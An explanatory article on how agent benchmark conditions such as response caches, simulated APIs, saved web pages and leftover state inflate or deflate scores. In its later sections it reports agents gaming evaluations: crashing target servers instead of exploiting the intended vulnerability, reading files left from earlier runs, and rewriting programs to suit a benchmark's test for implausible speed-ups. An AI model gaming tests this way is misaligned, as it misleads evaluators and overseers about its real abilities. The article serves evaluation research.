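# Environmental shortcuts in agent benchmarks: how cached responses, timeout fallbacks and stable test conditions can inflate scores

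## What an agent benchmark measures and how test conditions enter the score

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks, each with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure what an AI agent can do. The agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database, and reading what they return. Its score is usually the share of tasks it completes. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, note that such scores now inform technical reports, policy discussions and decisions about deployment. Most people who read a score in those places want to predict how well the agent will do similar work outside the test.

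The prediction can be wrong even when the marking is correct and the agent behaves honestly, because the result also depends on the test environment. The test's builders choose the prices, web pages and servers the agent will encounter, and often save, simplify or stabilize them so that other people can repeat the experiment. Some of these choices let an agent pass without the ability being tested, and others make a capable agent fail.

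### One task from instruction to grade

A benchmark might ask an agent to "find the cheapest flight from Boston to Lisbon on this date" and give it access to a flight-search API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. A run goes roughly as follows.

1. The *harness*, the software around the model, puts together a text containing the instruction and a description of the available tools, and passes it to the model.
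2. The model writes a *tool call*: a structured request that names the tool and fills in the origin, destination and date. At this point the call is only text.
3. The harness turns the text into a real request and sends it to the *environment*, which is everything the agent acts on during the test, including the API, files, network and clock.
4. The flight service returns a list of fares or an error. The harness adds the reply to the text, and the model takes another turn, perhaps to search for connections with one stop.
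5. The model writes its answer and the harness ends the run. The harness also ends it if the agent uses up its allowance of steps or time.
6. The *grader*, a program or another model, compares the result with the success criterion and records a pass or a fail.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces the harness to three procedures: one builds what the model sees, one executes its actions and collects the results, and one stops the run. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses the same boundary and places both the environment and the success criteria outside the harness. A single event can involve both the harness and the environment. If a slow server triggers a time limit, the server is part of the environment, but the limit may be a harness rule.

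Graders differ in what they inspect. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent announces that it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to customer service. Its airline half has 300 invented flights between 20 US cities, a customer played by a language model, and tools that read or change the booking records. At the end, the grader compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. Every tool is deterministic, so the same call on the same records always has the same result. This makes grading fast and objective, but it is also a test condition that few real airline systems share.

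The harness alone can change a score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, under one standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code. Across 22 benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that the reliability of rankings, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. Their analysis has separate terms for models, harnesses, tasks and benchmarks, but not for the environment, which usually comes with the benchmark.

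### Repeated runs

Language models produce varying output, so an agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Three measures deal with this. *pass@1* is the chance that a single run succeeds. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where one lucky success in several attempts is of little use. If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, and C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a, they estimate the two measures by averaging over tasks:

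pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With three successes in five runs, for example, pass^2 is 3/10 and pass@2 is 9/10.

The gap between them can be very large. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.70%, a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 fell less steeply, from 66.50% on a single run to 47.53% on all twenty. (If every task had carried the same 66.5% chance, twenty straight passes would happen less than once in a thousand tries. So Opus 5 must pass some tasks almost always and others seldom.)

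These measures assume that the runs are independent. Li and colleagues therefore reset the records and open a separate tool session for each attempt, because pass@k would be unreliable if runs shared database rows or stored tool results. Even with clean resets, all k runs take place in the same environment. In τ-bench, only the agent's and the simulated customer's wording changes between runs. If a saved price makes the task easier, it does so in every run, raising both pass@1 and pass^k. For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call for tests that vary the environment as well as repeat the run.

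### Environmental shortcuts and inflation

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say a task is valid when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the target ability. They treat whether the grader recognises success correctly as a separate question. A task has a shortcut when an agent can solve it without the target ability. An *environmental shortcut* is a test condition that lets an agent pass without the ability that readers take the score to show.

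Zhu, Jin and colleagues showed how much a broken "only if" can matter when they checked τ-bench's airline tasks. Some of those tasks include requests the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed them and scored 38% overall, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. This shortcut came from the choice of tasks and the marking, but stored data or frozen pages can break the same condition less visibly.

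The shortcut is a feature of the test. *Inflation* is the amount it adds to the score:

inflation = score in the test environment − average score over the environments that the score should predict

The agent, harness and tasks have to be the same on both sides of the comparison, or the difference will also include their effects. If some target environments are more common than others, the average should give the common ones more weight.

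Test conditions can also lower scores. Anthropic warns that leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent, and a simulated service may run less smoothly than the live one. Faults elsewhere in a test can also lower scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed overly strict grading and unclear tasks and used a less restrictive harness.

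Inflation can't be calculated with the formula until someone names the target environments. Suppose an agent passes 70% of the tasks in a test. If the score should predict its work with the same services on an ordinary day, and it passes 66% there, inflation is 4 points. If the same score should predict a year of use, with outages and redesigned websites, and the agent passes 50% under those conditions, inflation is 20 points. Hardy and colleagues use generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, to make the corresponding point about reliability. They argue that the analyst must first state the "universe" of conditions to which a result should extend, and that a benchmark on its own has no single reliability.

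A benchmark can legitimately be used to measure performance only in the test environment itself. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a controlled test to a wind tunnel, which engineers use to isolate the effect of a wing's shape rather than to reproduce real flight. Fixed data and steady servers are useful for this kind of test. For someone who wants to know only which of two models does better under identical conditions, the scores are by definition not inflated, because performance under those conditions is what they want to measure.

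That defence covers comparisons under the test conditions, but it extends to real use only if those artificial conditions help both models about equally. In the framework of Hardy and colleagues, an effect common to all models cancels out of a ranking, but an advantage that only some models get from a particular condition does not. Adding tasks does not average that advantage away. For harnesses, they calculate that even an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the number of harnesses stays small. The same algebra would apply to environments, but nobody can estimate the numbers from a leaderboard that offers only one environment per benchmark.

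Rabanser and colleagues varied the test conditions on two benchmarks with 15 models. They divided accuracy under injected faults, or under changed data formats, by accuracy in the ordinary test. They capped the result at 1, which hides any case where accuracy rose. Most models were near 1, so their accuracy in the ordinary test was little or no higher than under those particular disturbances. They caution that the changes they tried are only a subset of what deployed agents face.

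### Three passes that the agent did not earn

If the benchmark in the cheapest-flight example keeps a *response cache*, as StableToolBench does, it answers a repeated request with a saved response instead of making the call again. The agent asks for fares and immediately receives a list that someone recorded along with the answer key. A live service might have refused the request because too many had arrived at once, or the cheapest seat might have sold before the agent asked for the details. A competent agent would then have to notice the problem and search again. With the cache, the agent never has to do this, and its answer matches the key because both come from the same recording.

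If the call reaches a *timeout*, the point at which the harness stops waiting for a reply, the agent has no fares to compare. It might then use a *fallback*, a substitute for its intended method, and name the budget airline it associates with this journey from its training. If the task asks only for the airline and the guess is right, the grader records a pass even though the agent has seen no prices. Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders detect API interruptions and stop the evaluation, and that they choose answers too complex to guess. Either measure would prevent this pass.

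A site that never changes allows another shortcut. Suppose an agent is tested on a *snapshot*, a saved copy of a booking site, in which the cheapest fare is always in the top row of the results. An agent that just reads the top row will be right every time. On the live site, a redesign may move the table or a sponsored offer may take the top row, and the agent will then give a wrong answer.

An agent that passed in one of these ways may still have the ability being tested. The one that read a stored fare might also have coped with a live service, but its pass gives no evidence either way. A test can therefore contain a shortcut without inflating scores, if the agents that took it would have passed anyway.

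In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an early statement of the problem, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues pointed out that an agent that can book flights today but breaks when the booking site changes its layout would not be very useful. Their main case was WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks that includes copies of six websites and does not model how real sites change over time. The leading agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, it added a fixed ending to the web address, a rule that would fail if the site changed its address scheme. Kapoor and colleagues argued from the design of such rules that the score would mislead anyone choosing an agent for real websites, but they did not report a rerun on altered sites, so the size of the inflation remained unknown. They also found a test condition that could lower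 scores. The Reddit copy limited how often an agent could post, which made posting tasks much more likely to fail when run one after another. They held that benchmark developers should be responsible for closing shortcuts, because designing a sound test is much easier than inspecting every agent.

### Learned answers and gamed graders

An agent can also pass undeservedly because its model was trained on the test questions and answers. This problem comes from the model's training, so a memorized answer works in any environment where it is still correct. Replacing a cache with a live service removes the cache's help but not the memorized answer. The two problems can also combine. If the test uses a snapshot of old fares, a memorized fare still passes after the live fare has changed.

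Grader gaming depends on what the agent does during the run. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test implements it. It distinguishes grader gaming from "solution contamination", in which the model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, for instance by searching the internet for a walkthrough. In the center's own logs, Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security challenges, and in at least 4.8% of runs on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

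The agent that received a stored fare did not do this. It sent the same request it would have sent to the live service, so a reviewer who searches its transcript for suspicious behaviour, as Hamin and Edelman advise, may find none. Other cases are less clear. In internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history of files left over from earlier runs. Whether that was cheating is debatable, since the environment had exposed the information that the model used. Starting each run from a clean environment removes the advantage either way.

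## Cached and simulated API responses

A benchmark that depends on live APIs degrades as their owners change them, limit how often they can be called, or shut them down. ToolBench, released in 2023, asks agents to carry out requests using thousands of public APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues reran four of its methods some months later for *StableToolBench* (2024), all four scored lower than in the original results. They then had GPT-4 Turbo write test calls to the APIs, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the caller lacked authorization.

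We can learn little about the agent from a score that falls for these reasons. Guo and colleagues therefore built a substitute for the APIs that keeps responding after the originals are gone. The substitute makes results easier to repeat, but also removes work that an agent using live services would have to do.

### StableToolBench's virtual server

An agent tested on StableToolBench sends its requests to a virtual server, which handles them as follows.

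1. The request names an endpoint, meaning one function of an API, and gives its arguments, such as a city and a date. The server searches its response cache for the same endpoint with the same arguments.
2. If it finds them (a *cache hit*), it returns the saved response.
3. If it doesn't (a *cache miss*), it calls the real API and passes on the response if the call succeeds.
4. If the real call fails, an *API simulator* takes over. GPT-4 Turbo reads the API's documentation and up to five real calls from the cache, and writes a response that the API might have given.
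5. The server saves the new response, whether real or simulated, so that the next identical request is a hit.

Because of the last step, a cache hit can return a response that a language model invented weeks earlier. The hit rate therefore doesn't show how much of a test relied on real data, unless the log records where each response originally came from.

By February 2024 the cache held 164,980 responses, which Guo and colleagues had filtered from an initial 352,630. They kept some error messages for realism.

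Guo and colleagues tested the effect of outages by making 0, 10, 20 or 50% of working tools return a fixed failure message. Without the virtual server, scores on one group of ToolBench tasks dropped considerably as more tools failed. With the server, which sent every call to a disabled tool to the simulator, average scores over all six groups barely changed. Even with half the tools disabled, they attributed the changes to ordinary variance.

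The flat scores are good for repeatability, but they are a poor guide to how an agent copes with unreliable services, because an agent that handles outages badly loses no points. The drop without the server is an imperfect measure of inflation. Disabled tools stayed disabled, so some tasks probably became impossible for any agent, and the drop includes those as well as tasks that a more resourceful agent could have finished another way.

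The scores in these experiments are for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of their time, and are now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark's public leaderboard was marked as "sleeping" on StableToolBench's Hugging Face page, but researchers still use the tasks and the server as a fixed setup for comparing methods. *Notation Matters* (2026) uses them to compare data formats, and describes a shorter procedure in which a GPT-4-based simulator answers every cache miss. *ParaTool* (2026) recommends the server as a way to deal with offline endpoints, quota limits and changing response formats.

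In *From Relevance to Validity*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing tools from a library of 3,442. On 120 StableToolBench queries with cached execution, their method completed 29.17% with GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with 20.83% for the strongest competing method. With Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 20.83% and 12.50%. All methods ran under the same conditions, so the comparison between them is fair, but Dong and colleagues caution that the completion rates may not transfer to live API failures.

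### What a saved response leaves out

A cache hit spares the agent several problems that a live service can cause. An outage can't block the call, so the agent never has to retry or look for an alternative. It also doesn't have to decide how long to wait, and Guo and colleagues count the shorter delays among the benefits of their cache. If the original call needed a login, the saved response still arrives after that login has expired. As in the cheapest-flight example, the agent also never hits a rate limit (a cap on how often it may call the service) or sees the data change between two calls.

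*MCP-Atlas* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 tasks that run on 36 production servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The live endpoints impose rate limits, split results over several pages, and return mismatched data formats and temporary errors. Simulated environments usually omit all of these difficulties.

Benchmark builders may also remove difficulties when they choose the tools. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks they could replay offline for training and testing. They found about 3,000 MCP servers, of which roughly 900 offered at least one tool, and kept 240. They excluded any server that required a login or whose responses depended on earlier calls.

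The technical reason for excluding servers of the latter kind is that a cache that looks up only the endpoint and its arguments doesn't account for what the agent did before the call. Suppose an agent tries to add a book to a shopping basket and then requests the basket's contents. The cache returns the basket from the recording, which may contain the book even if this agent failed to add it, or may be empty even if it succeeded.

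Cached errors can make a test harder than real use. If the cache holds a temporary error, an agent that sensibly retries will get the same error every time, while the real service might have recovered in seconds.

### Whose requests are in the cache

Of StableToolBench's 164,980 saved responses, 136,592 (83%) came from new experiments rather than from ToolBench's original data. Most of the cache therefore consists of responses to calls that earlier agents made. It will usually contain the responses needed by a new agent that works in the same way, but will have more gaps for one that takes an equally good but unusual route.

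Guo and colleagues measured hit rates of 96.5 to 97.0% for four methods that had already contributed calls to the cache, and 75.8 to 91.4% for four methods using newer models. With an earlier version of the cache that held 91.6% of the final entries, all eight methods had hit rates of only about 35%. The last 13,828 entries must therefore have supplied most of the hits, presumably because they came from runs on the same test tasks.

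The published scores give little support to the inference that the cache raised the scores of the older methods. With depth-first search, a method in which the agent can back out of a dead end and try another path, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a cache hit rate of 97.0% and scored 63.0%. The November 2023 version had a hit rate of 75.8% with the same method and scored 62.2%. The comparison could hide a small cache effect, because the models are different and Guo and colleagues measured hits and scores in separate runs. But a cache miss in StableToolBench puts the agent at little disadvantage, since the real API or the simulator will usually provide a usable response.

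Firefly's simulator returns the saved response when a request matches exactly. When the request is only similar, a language model selects a saved response, writes a new one based on the closest examples, or returns an error. Over 124,765 calls by one small model at different stages of training, the simulator replayed real responses in 51.5% of cases, generated new ones in 13.8% and returned errors in 34.7%.

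Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that takes a valid new route may receive errors. They argue that this is rare, because 66.8% of the calls in failed runs differed greatly from the saved ones, compared with 13.8% in successful runs. Bad calls could explain this difference, but it would also appear if the simulator rejected good calls and the runs failed as a result. Sending a sample of the rejected calls to the live servers would show which explanation is right.

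Training in the simulator might give a model a further advantage by teaching it which requests the simulator accepts. After training on 4,944 Firefly tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B improved from 28.1% to 41.5% on 200 unseen tasks, almost level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 42.2%. Some of this gain may come from learning how the simulator behaves, which Sonnet had no chance to do. That can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-4B also improved on benchmarks with other tools, for example from 19.4% to 26.0% on MCP-Atlas. But Lu and colleagues compared it with Sonnet only on their own test, so the near-tie may not hold elsewhere.

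### From hit rate to score

A simple formula shows how a cache can affect the total. Let h be the share of tasks for which the cache supplies every response, s_hit the agent's success rate on those tasks, and s_miss its success rate on the rest. Then:

score = h × s_hit + (1 − h) × s_miss

Suppose the cache covers 80% of tasks, and an agent succeeds on 70% of those tasks and 30% of the rest. Its score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If the cache covers only half the tasks and the success rates stay the same, the score falls to 0.50. Two equally skilled agents could therefore score 12 points apart just because one makes more requests that are in the cache.

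To measure the inflation, a tester has to know how the agent would do on the *same* cached tasks with live APIs. The difference between s_hit and s_miss doesn't show this, because common requests are more likely to be in the cache and tasks built from them may also be easier. If the agent's success rate on the cached tasks fell from 0.7 to 0.6 with live APIs, the total would be 0.54 and the inflation 8 points. If it stayed at 0.7, there would be no inflation, despite the large gap between hits and misses. The most direct way to find out is to switch the cache on and off at random for the same tasks.

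Published hit rates usually count calls rather than tasks, which can make coverage look more complete than it is. Suppose each task takes five calls, and each call has the same independent chance of a hit. At a hit rate of 97% per call, about 86% of tasks run entirely from the cache. At 77.8%, the rate for GPT-4 Turbo with depth-first search, only about 29% do. In practice, misses probably cluster in certain tasks, which would narrow the gap between the per-call and per-task rates.

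### Simulated APIs

A simulated response can be plausible without being true, which Guo and colleagues consider acceptable. They argue that if a user asks about today's weather, the simulator needs to return a reasonable temperature, not necessarily the actual one. They showed three people pairs of real and simulated responses from 70 APIs, and the judges could not reliably tell them apart. If anything, the judges found the simulated responses more lifelike.

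The grader in StableToolBench is also a language model, so an agent can pass by accurately reporting a made-up temperature. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which one language model invents the tool outputs and another judges, among other things, whether the agent's answer agrees with them. A pass in such a test is evidence that the agent can call tools and use what they return, but not that a user would have received a correct answer.

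In the most direct comparison, simulating APIs with GPT-4o lowered agents' scores, even though a simulator always returns something. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, wanted to replace this general-purpose simulator with a model trained for the job. They trained a small language model, MirrorAPI, to reproduce real responses to requests collected from more than 7,000 APIs. They then ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and an older model, ToolLLaMA, on 158 new queries with the real APIs, a simulation by GPT-4o, and a simulation by MirrorAPI. Success rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, while those with the GPT-4o simulator were significantly lower.

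Simulated tools can make an agent perform worse. *MCP-Persona* (2026) notes that a simulator may fail because it has no record of something the agent needs, such as a particular user's ID. Checking the paper's own simulator against 50 recorded interactions required first rebuilding the starting data for each one. *Gecko* (2026) tested whether a language model could judge an agent's success from simulated tool responses. Simulation made agents look worse in that experiment, because the judge recognised 91.3% of the true successes, fewer than when it saw real responses, while its accuracy on failures stayed at 87.5%.

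Simulators can also be too lenient. In testing MirrorAPI, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 requests that had failed on real APIs. Its responses averaged 36.0 for similarity to the real ones, on a scale where 100 means identical, compared with 63.1 for successful requests. They don't report how often GPT-4o supplied data where the real API had returned an error, but each such response would hide a mistake by the agent.

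The choice of simulator is a test condition in its own right. When Guo and colleagues tried two versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator in their 2024 experiments, each at two settings for randomness, the score of one agent ranged from 73.2% to 77.3%. They considered such changes acceptable. Repeated grading of the same answers varied by only about one point, though, so a four-point difference could easily matter in a close comparison. (They ran the agent just once per setting, and part of the difference may be the agent's own variation.)

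To make the comparison with real APIs fair, Guo and colleagues removed every query for which a tool was unavailable. The experiment can therefore show whether simulated content changes the score, but not how much an agent gains when outages disappear. MirrorAPI can reject a bad request but doesn't imitate connection problems, because the about 10,000 failed calls in its training data were all caused by faulty parameters.

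The absence of API failures may affect some methods more than others. In the 2024 tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 63.0% with depth-first search and 46.6% with chain-of-thought, in which the agent follows a single line of reasoning. In 2025, with a version of MirrorAPI adapted to StableToolBench, GPT-4o scored 30.9% and 32.0%, respectively. Guo and colleagues think the advantage of searching probably shrank because fewer APIs failed, so agents had less reason to try again. If so, the test environment undervalues agents that recover well from failures. This explanation is far from certain, because the agent, simulator and grader had all changed, and the 2024 server already hid most outages.

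### Copies of the model's own output

Evaluation software can also save the model's own answers. This helps during development, for example when someone is improving a grader and doesn't want to pay for the same answers again. It becomes a problem when the software returns a saved answer instead of running the model again.

Suppose an agent has a 0.6 chance of passing a task. With four independent runs:

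pass^4 = 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

pass@4 = 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97

If an agent has a 60% pass rate and the last three of its four runs are copies of the first, all four pass or fail together. The expected rates of passing all four runs and of passing at least one are then both 0.6. This makes the agent look far more consistent than it is, and less able to succeed when given several chances. The average pass@1 remains correct, but its margin of error is too small if the runs are treated as independent. Four independent runs would halve the standard error that comes from the model's randomness, but copies don't reduce it.

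Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute, guards against this. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, a page of its documentation, a user who turns on the cache gets a saved output only if several things match:

- the model's name and web address;
- the whole message history;
- the available tools and the generation settings;
- the number of the repetition, which Inspect calls an epoch.

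Run 2 of a task therefore can't receive the output of run 1, unless the user sets an option called "per_epoch" to false.

This keeps runs separate within an evaluation, but not necessarily between evaluations. UK AISI's list includes neither the date nor an identifier for the whole evaluation, and saved outputs last a week by default. Someone who repeats an evaluation on Thursday with Monday's settings and cache could receive Monday's outputs, and might mistake the identical score for a successful replication. A short model name such as "gpt-5.5" can also start to refer to a newer version while the cache still returns the old version's answers, so UK AISI recommends names that include the version.

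An agent's message history includes tool responses, which gives some protection against reusing cached model outputs. If a price or timestamp changes, the history no longer matches the cached one, and the model has to generate new output from that point on. If the tool responses are cached too, the history can keep matching, and the whole run can be a copy of an earlier one.

*Response Cache*, in the documentation for the evaluation package lmms-eval, tells users to delete a model's cache folder to force a new evaluation. LatticeFlow AI's *Caching* explains that the company's platform reuses the results of earlier tasks by default, but users can choose a policy that ignores them.

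Several model providers offer prompt caching, which differs from response caching because the model still generates a new output. The provider reuses only its processing of text the model has already read, which makes long conversations cheaper. Runs that share a prompt cache can therefore differ from one another.

### State left by earlier runs

Some information carries over from one run to the next unintentionally. *I-PTC* (2026) describes a benchmark with ten simulated services, including calendars, restaurant bookings and the payment app Venmo. Like the tools in τ-bench, the services are deterministic. But some calls, such as booking a table or sending money, change the records, so the test is repeatable only if someone restores the starting state before every run.

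A record left over from an earlier run can inflate or deflate a score, depending on the grader. For example, an agent might be asked to pay a friend $20 for lunch, and nobody resets the records after the first agent sends the payment. If the grader checks only that a $20 payment exists, the next agent can pass without doing anything. If the grader compares the records with one exact final state, an agent that does the task properly will fail, because there are now two payments.

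The obvious remedy is to reset state between evaluation runs, as *MCP-Atlas* does by restarting its servers. Nobody seems to have measured how much leftover state has inflated published scores. The effect probably varies a great deal, since it depends on the order of the runs and on which earlier agents succeeded.

Leftover state can have an especially large effect in benchmarks that measure speed. If a program saves its result on the first run and reads it back on later runs, it will look extremely fast when timed repeatedly. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked seven combinations of model and harness to speed up twelve slow programs, and scored each result by dividing the old running time by the new one. Its instructions for reviewers include a check for programs that work only because of hidden state, such as caches, temporary files or background processes.

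The extreme results had somewhat different causes. After the first round, a few speed-ups were too large to be credible, including one of 492.8×. Cui and colleagues examined the agents' work and listed seven invalid cases, several of which they call "answer synthesis". In the case they describe in detail, the agent studied how the benchmark tested the program and then changed the code to suit that test. Their revised rules show what such a trick can look like, because they require a lookup function to return values that the program has actually stored instead of working them out from a predictable pattern in the test data.

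Cui and colleagues discarded one of the seven results and replaced the other six with new evaluations under the stricter rules. The six new speed-ups were at most 13.1×, and three were 1.2× or less. These were new evaluations with a single run each, so the drop from the original figures does not measure inflation exactly, but it is far too large to be timing noise. The programs with inflated speed-ups could still return correct output.

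These agents created the shortcut themselves, unlike an agent that unknowingly receives a cached fare, so their behaviour is close to grader gaming. But saving a result can also be good engineering, because if real users often ask for the same calculation, a program that stores the answer serves them faster. Cui and colleagues therefore judge such cases individually, asking whether the speed-up would remain on equivalent test data that the agent had never seen.

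## Saved web pages compared with the live web

Web pages change and disappear just as APIs do, so many benchmark builders save the pages a task needs and run the test on the copies. Such a snapshot replaces more than a response cache does, since the cache only answers particular calls that someone made earlier. The snapshot replaces the pages themselves and usually the search engine that finds them. The agent can send any query, but can find only what the builders saved.

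### Building a snapshot

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a snapshot for the web-search questions of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), most of which take several searches to answer. They downloaded the source pages that the original dataset lists for each question, added others that a simulated search found for the same question, and mixed in irrelevant snippets as noise. They used a language model to summarize the text and a keyword index to make the collection searchable offline.

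When a benchmark uses saved and cleaned web pages, the page with the answer is always available, even if the live site has moved it or blocks automated visitors. The text is shorter and cleaner, so menus and advertisements take up less of the agent's limited reading capacity. The agent also has less searching to do, because it looks through a small collection instead of the whole web.

How the builders choose the pages also matters. Zhu, Li and colleagues also made a snapshot for the research tasks of MultiAgentBench, in which a team of agents reads part of a published paper and proposes a new research idea. They used agents built on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 to collect papers that the tasks' starting papers cited or implied, 2,598 in total. A weaker agent tested on this snapshot therefore searches papers that stronger agents have already found.

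Some snapshots have to recreate the web as it stood on a certain date, and later information can leak into them. *OWE-Bench* (2026) describes a snapshot that hides everything after a task's cutoff. As a test for leaks, a model used it to forecast 150 questions from the betting site Polymarket whose outcomes were already known. The forecasts were about as accurate as the market's own prices at the cutoff, as expected without a serious leak. With a simple filter on publication dates, which lets later content through, the model beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome). The stricter snapshot's search results still slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent only after the cutoff, about as much as live search does.

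### The same harness with live and saved pages

Zhu, Li and colleagues tested two models on each of the two benchmarks, once with live access and once with the snapshot. They used the same harness throughout, allowed at most 20 steps, and set the models' randomness to zero.

The BFCL scores are percentages of questions answered correctly. For the research tasks, a language model rates each idea from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and the score is the average rating as a percentage of 5, so the lowest possible score is 20. The table also gives the average number of input tokens (pieces of text the model had to read) per task.

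| Benchmark | Model | Live score | Snapshot score | Gain | Input tokens, live | Input tokens, snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 59.0 | 34.5 | 126,900 | 16,900 |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 | 7.5 | 66,200 | 36,800 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3 | 33.3 | 7.0 | 141,500 | 51,700 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6 | 68.3 | 37.7 | 181,300 | 184,400 |

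All four models scored higher with the snapshot than on the live web. The results don't include margins of error, so the two large gains are firmer evidence than the two of about 7 points. The models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent's score might drop less on the live web.

Input tokens fell by 87% for Qwen3, 44% for Gemini and 63% for Llama. Qwen3 averaged 4.3 steps in both conditions, so the drop came from much shorter results rather than fewer requests. But GPT-4o-mini made the largest gain even though its input grew slightly. Shorter input can't explain that gain, although more relevant text could.

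The snapshot also changed the gaps between models' scores. On BFCL, Gemini led Qwen3 by 46.5 points with live access but by only 19.5 with the snapshot. On the research tasks, GPT-4o-mini led Llama by 4.3 points with live access and by 35.0 with the snapshot. The same model led in each pair under both conditions, but anyone using the snapshot scores to decide whether that model was worth a higher price would have misjudged its advantage on the live web.

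A smaller comparison, in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points in the same direction. It tested one model, DR-Rubric-8B, with saved documents and with a live search service. The model scored 54.3 both times on GPQA, whose exam questions don't depend on search, but moderately lower with the live service on two benchmarks that rely heavily on search. The paper attributes the difference to the saved documents all being highly relevant. It concludes that results with saved documents still represent real-world search, partly because the model remained stronger on the same benchmarks. Because the comparison covers only one model, it can't show whether a ranking of models would stay the same with live search.

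### What went wrong on the live web

To see where their gap came from, Zhu, Li and colleagues examined individual runs on three BFCL questions.

One task was to name the richest billionaire from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea, according to Forbes in April 2025. The agent worked out that the country was China using either live or saved pages. With the saved pages, it answered Zhang Yiming, which matches the answer key. On the live web, it repeated the name Zhong Shanshan from an outdated Wikipedia summary in the search results. In a variant without such summaries, the agent had to open the pages itself, and the Forbes site repeatedly blocked it. After 20 steps it settled on Changpeng Zhao, the only candidate named in an article it could read in full.

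The live runs met real obstacles, but the successful run on a saved page isn't very convincing. In the 176-character Forbes record that Zhu, Li and colleagues quote, Zhang had moved up to *second* place on a wealth ranking, which doesn't by itself show that he was the richest. The agent seems to have passed because the snapshot contained the right name, which makes the record a small environmental shortcut.

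Another question requires identifying the current headmaster of Worth School in Britain. The snapshot held two pages from the school's website, one announcing a future head and the other a welcome from the current one, and the agent told them apart correctly. The live site blocked the agent's requests. The agent still came up with the right name, Stuart McPherson, and searched for it, but couldn't confirm it and ran out of steps without giving a definite answer. This example is the strongest argument for using the snapshot, because it avoided the block but still required the agent to distinguish the two headmasters.

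A third question depends on the hometown of the martial artist Jon Jones. The answer key assumes Rochester, New York, and the agent did too when it used the snapshot. Live search listed Endicott first, and the agent spent the rest of the run looking for the spouse of Endicott's mayor. Neither result is much evidence about the agent, because the question is ambiguous. The snapshot led the agent to the key's interpretation for much the same reason that a cached fare matches a recorded answer.

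The format of the pages also differed. The live tool returned about 13,000 characters for a Wikipedia article on the tea, beginning with a long run of menus. The short Forbes record is from a different page, so comparing the two lengths only illustrates the difference.

In all of these cases the snapshot run passed and the live run failed. Zhu, Li and colleagues selected the cases to show what can happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Some live failures are also unrelated to the web. On a fourth question, Gemini-2.5-Flash stopped after three steps without finding the answer when it ran in BFCL's own harness, but found it on the same live web with the UniACE harness.

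### Two readings of the gap

The snapshot may have removed failures that the model did not cause, in which case the live scores are too low. When a site blocks the agent's software, the model cannot open the page however well it chooses its searches, so a tester who wants to know how well the model reasons has little reason to count that run against it.

A snapshot may remove part of the task. Searching the live web means choosing among thousands of pages, noticing that a ranking is out of date, and finding another source when the first is unavailable. If the snapshot consists mostly of relevant pages in tidy summaries, the agent has much less of this to do, and its scores are too high.

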